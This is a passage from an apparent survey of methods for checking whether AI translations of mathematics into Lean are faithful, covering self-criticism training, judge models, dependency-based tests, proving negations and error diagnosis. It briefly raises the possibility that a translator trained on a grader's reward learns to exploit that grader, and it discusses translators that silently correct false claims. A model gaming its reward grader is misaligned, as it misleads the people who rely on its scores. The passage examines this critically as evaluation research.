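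Rewarding accurate criticism made no difference on the two easier sets and added 5.2 points on PutnamBench. Writing criticism at all seems to matter more. On PutnamBench, the version that translates in one pass scored 8.6 points below the version that criticises itself but had no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without clipping slightly worsened results overall.

Neither automatic grader is independent of the training. Qwen3-235B, which produced these scores, had also rewarded the criticisms, and the second grader, CriticLean, had rewarded the final statements. The model's average lead over the Goedel formalizer of the same size was 14.8 points when graded by Qwen3-235B and 18.0 when graded by CriticLean. A model that had learned to exploit CriticLean would show a larger lead under that grader, but so might a model that had not, if CriticLean is more lenient towards its style.

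Human reviewers accepted 86.1% of the model's translations on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet. These rates are close to the automatic scores, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Chen and colleagues report no human grades for other systems or for PutnamBench, where self-criticism helped most.

### Grading with an outside judge

Hirtz and colleagues used different models to guide the drafts and to grade the results. In their system, Sage, a rater scores each draft on seven scales, and the draft must reach a cutoff on every one. Some scales concern missing, wrong or extra conditions, and others concern style, such as whether the code uses Mathlib's own concepts. When a draft fails, a corrector receives Lean's first few errors, the rater's objections and a suggested repair that the program has already tried to compile. The rater and the translator are both Qwen3.6-27B. Gemma4-31B, a model from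 another company, then grades the result four times and must approve it every time.

The table shows the results for 300 Omni-MATH problems, with up to five rounds of correction. The translator also received each problem's solution, so it didn't have to guess the answer.

| Feedback | Compile | Compile and pass Sage's rater | Compile and pass Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 54.7% | 52.7% |
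| Compiler | 95.0% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Compiler and rater | 96.0% | 93.7% | 77.3% |

Feedback on meaning added 19.0 points when scored by Sage's own rater, but 2.3 points (seven problems) when scored by Gemma. At least 49 of the final translations passed the rater's check but not Gemma's, and either judge could be wrong about any of them. The rater's verdict matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 32 of 45 drafts chosen to be difficult (71%).

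Without the solutions, the rater's feedback added 7.6 points as judged by Gemma, from 42.7% to 50.3%. The true gain may be larger, because the examples in Gemma's instructions favour statements that contain an explicit answer, and 77% of its rejections of Sage's output were for lacking one. This bias is unlikely to explain the small gain when solutions were available, because about 90% of those translations contained the answer.

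Changing the underlying model helped more than adding the rater. When Hirtz and colleagues replaced Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.8-27B, the share that compiled and passed Gemma rose from 77.3% to 85.7%.

The consistency check's 14-point gain on ProverBench would probably shrink under an outside judge too, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Later theorems as tests

A misstated theorem often fails when someone tries to use it. In *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) use this to check theorems without a judge. They take a theorem from an existing Lean project and have a model write the statement and proof again from an English description. The new version replaces the original under the same name, and Lean recompiles every theorem that depends on it. The new version passes only if they all compile.

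Their main example is the claim that the order of addition doesn't matter. Here is a simplified version:

```lean
theorem comm (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b   -- right
-- theorem comm (a b : ℕ) : a + b = a + b := rfl             -- wrong

theorem cancel (a b c : ℕ) (h : a + b = c + a) : b = c := by
  rw [comm c a] at h            -- h should become a + b = a + c
  exact Nat.add_left_cancel h   -- remove a from both sides
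```

Both versions of `comm` compile on their own, with complete proofs. The proof of the later theorem `cancel` uses `comm` to turn *c* + *a* into *a* + *c*, so that *a* comes first on both sides. The right version does this, but the wrong version replaces *c* + *a* with itself, so the last line has nothing to cancel and `cancel` fails to compile.

The test can also reject a faithful theorem. Suppose the model writes commutativity the other way round:

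```lean
theorem comm (a b : ℕ) : b + a = a + b := Nat.add_comm b a
```

This means the same thing, but `comm c a` now reads *a* + *c* = *c* + *a*. Lean's `rw` command searches the hypothesis for the equation's left side, *a* + *c*, doesn't find it, and stops with an error. So a logically correct theorem may not fit where the original did, although Kim and colleagues argue that it should and that false rejections are therefore rare.

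The test covered 2,206 theorems from five projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 80.3% of its theorems compiling but only 38.9% passing. The 41-point gap includes both theorems with the wrong meaning and theorems with incompatible wording, and nobody reviewed the rejected theorems to separate the two. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, passed 36.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5 at 37.7%, which suggests that the test doesn't mainly measure understanding.

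The test also misses errors in any part of a theorem that later proofs do not use. It works only when there are later theorems, and existing evaluation benchmarks supplied only 12 suitable problems because later theorems do not build on competition problems. The test is better suited to libraries and textbook projects, where later results rely on earlier ones.

### Proving a statement and its negation

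A prover can test a translation directly if the source claim is known to be true or false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) names two failures: error induction, in which a valid claim becomes a statement that Lean can refute, and silent correction, in which an invalid claim becomes one that Lean can prove.

One trial used 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and a language model altered each step to make it invalid. A translator then formalized both versions, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove each result and its negation. One step assumes that 3^*x* = 5, and the alteration changed a later 45 to 51. The translator Kimina-Autoformalizer made *x* a real number in the original step but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the altered statement is vacuously true and the prover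 can prove it.

The benchmark combines the failures into a lower bound on unfaithfulness. Suppose a system translates 100 valid steps and their 100 altered versions. The prover refutes 5 of the valid ones and proves 30 of the altered ones, and 10 of each do not compile. These 55 failures in 200 translations mean that at least 27.5% are unfaithful. A weak prover lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The bound could be too high if some altered steps were still valid, but excluding the 2.2% that a panel of models judged valid barely changed the results.

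All four specialised translators in the study often corrected errors silently. The Goedel formalizer preserved valid steps best, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder datasets. Part of the reason may be that more of its translations compile, which gives the prover more statements to prove. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected errors much less often. Silent correction matters most when people use translation to check a model's reasoning, because it hides the mistakes they are looking for. It also matters for textbooks that contain false exercises.

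A provable statement can still be a wrong translation. Cornish and colleagues describe a translator that writes 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. It passes the whole test, although its output contains almost nothing from the source. A more realistic translator could replace a theorem with a special case, which is also true and provable.

The altered versions catch some errors that a proof alone would miss. The tea-club translation contains an impossible condition on the Board, so a prover can prove it at once, and the result looks correct because the original problem is valid. Now suppose someone changes the problem to claim that nobody has had tea with anyone else in their group. This is false, because the Board alone can't be divided that way. If the translator repeated the impossible condition, the new statement would still be provable, and the test would report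 a silent correction.

### Diagnosing the error

FormalRx-8B, which Wang and colleagues built on their 28 error categories, classifies mistakes more finely than Sage's rater does. It gives a verdict, names a category, points to the faulty code and proposes a corrected statement. For most of its training examples, Claude Sonnet 4 had inserted one known error into a correct statement. On 7,030 new examples of this kind, FormalRx-8B missed 16% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 18% of the correct statements. It chose the right category for 64% of the examples and proposed a right correction for 73%.

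FormalRx-8B did worse on naturally occurring errors. The table uses ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 expert-labelled statements that Chen and colleagues compiled from miniF2F and ProofNet. The rates are calculated from published precision and recall, so they may be off by a few points. The three teams that published those figures used different prompts.

| Check | Errors missed | False alarms on faithful statements |
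|---|---|---|
| Sage's rater | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 8% |
| FormalRx-8B | 35% | 27% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 35% | 3% |
| CriticLean-14B | 41% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 2% |

Every check misses at least about a quarter of the errors. CriticLean misses about four in ten, yet it supplied the main reward for ReForm. Almost half of the errors FormalRx-8B reports are false alarms. Its diagnoses could still save a reviewer time by showing which part of the statement to read first, but they have not been tested on natural mistakes because ConsistencyCheck does not label the kind or location of errors.

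The checks also differ in cost, and they tend to miss different errors:

| Check | Cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in the loop | About 3 to 8 tool calls per problem for Guo and colleagues | Errors that several models share, such as the tea-club condition |
| Later theorems | Recompiling part of a project, which must already exist | Errors in parts that later proofs do not use |
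| Proof and negation | Up to four proof searches per source step, plus an altered source | True statements that differ from the source |
| Diagnosis | One pass of an 8-billion-parameter model, after training | Errors unlike those in its training data |

Combining two of these methods should therefore catch more than adding a second judge of the same kind, but none of these studies tested such a combination.

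### Reporting the results

Studies should publish the compile rate next to the faithfulness rate, because the two together show what kind of failure a method repaired. With *c* again for the compile rate and *q* for the faithful share of compiling outputs, the difference in faithfulness between two systems splits exactly into two parts:

*c*₂*q*₂ − *c*₁*q*₁ = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) × (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2 + (*q*₂ − *q*₁) × (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2

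The first part is the gain from compiling more often, and the second is the gain from getting the meaning right more often among outputs that compile. The table shows this split for four of the comparisons above.

| Comparison | Grader | Gain in faithfulness (points) | From compiling more often | From better meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage with solutions, no feedback to full feedback | Gemma | 24.6 | 22.1 | 2.5 |
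| Tool Feedback on ProverBench, no tools to both | Its own judges | 28.9 | 18.1 | 10.7 |
| Goedel to Tool Feedback on CombiBench | Experts | 27.0 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Goedel 8B to ReForm 8B on ProofNet | Qwen3-235B | 18.3 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Nine tenths of Sage's 24.6-point gain comes from repairing code that did not compile, so crediting all of it to semantic correction would be misleading. ReForm's gain comes mostly from semantic correction, if its grader is accurate.

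A study should also name the judge, state whether that judge or a related model guided or rewarded the translator, and give the judge's rates of missed errors and false alarms on natural mistakes. If the judge that grades the translations also guided or rewarded the translator, the study needs a second grader that did neither.

Human reviewers should also grade some of the outputs without seeing the automatic verdicts. The sample should include both accepted and rejected outputs from the baseline and the new system. Small samples can reveal large differences, such as the 27-point difference on CombiBench, but not small ones. The experts' figures on ProverBench were 81% and 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, reviewers would need to grade about 1,400 outputs from each system if the two samples used different problems.
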